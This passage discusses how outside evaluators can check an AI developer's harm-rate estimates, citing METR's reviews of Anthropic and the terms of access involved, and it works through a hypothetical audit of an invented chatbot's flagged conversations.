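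Outside evaluators aren't automatically independent either. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the field's science and independence. Under Anthropic's policy, its reviewers should have no financial interest in the company and should not depend on it and similar companies for all their revenue and reputation. These conditions are sensible for anyone who holds a gold set, but an evaluator who meets them still depends on the developer for access.

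METR's reviews show how much the terms of access can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, drew on far more confidential material. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. An evaluator of harm rates needs the same right, because user privacy will always justify withholding some conversations.

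The case for outside control is strongest for a small audit set, which can exist alongside the developer's own gold set. The outsider randomly selects 400 of the invented chatbot's 1,899 flagged conversations and chooses clinicians to label them. The clinicians read the conversations on the organisation's own computers, with names removed, and the organisation's experts label the same 400 separately. Suppose the clinicians find 188 harmful and the organisation's experts find 140. Scaled to all the flagged conversations, those results give estimates of about 890 and 660 harmful conversations. The two groups can then check the disputed conversations against the definition together, to find out whether the organisation's experts have become lenient or the text allows both readings. The organisation keeps the right to revise its definition, but it can no longer change how its experts apply the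 text without someone else noticing.
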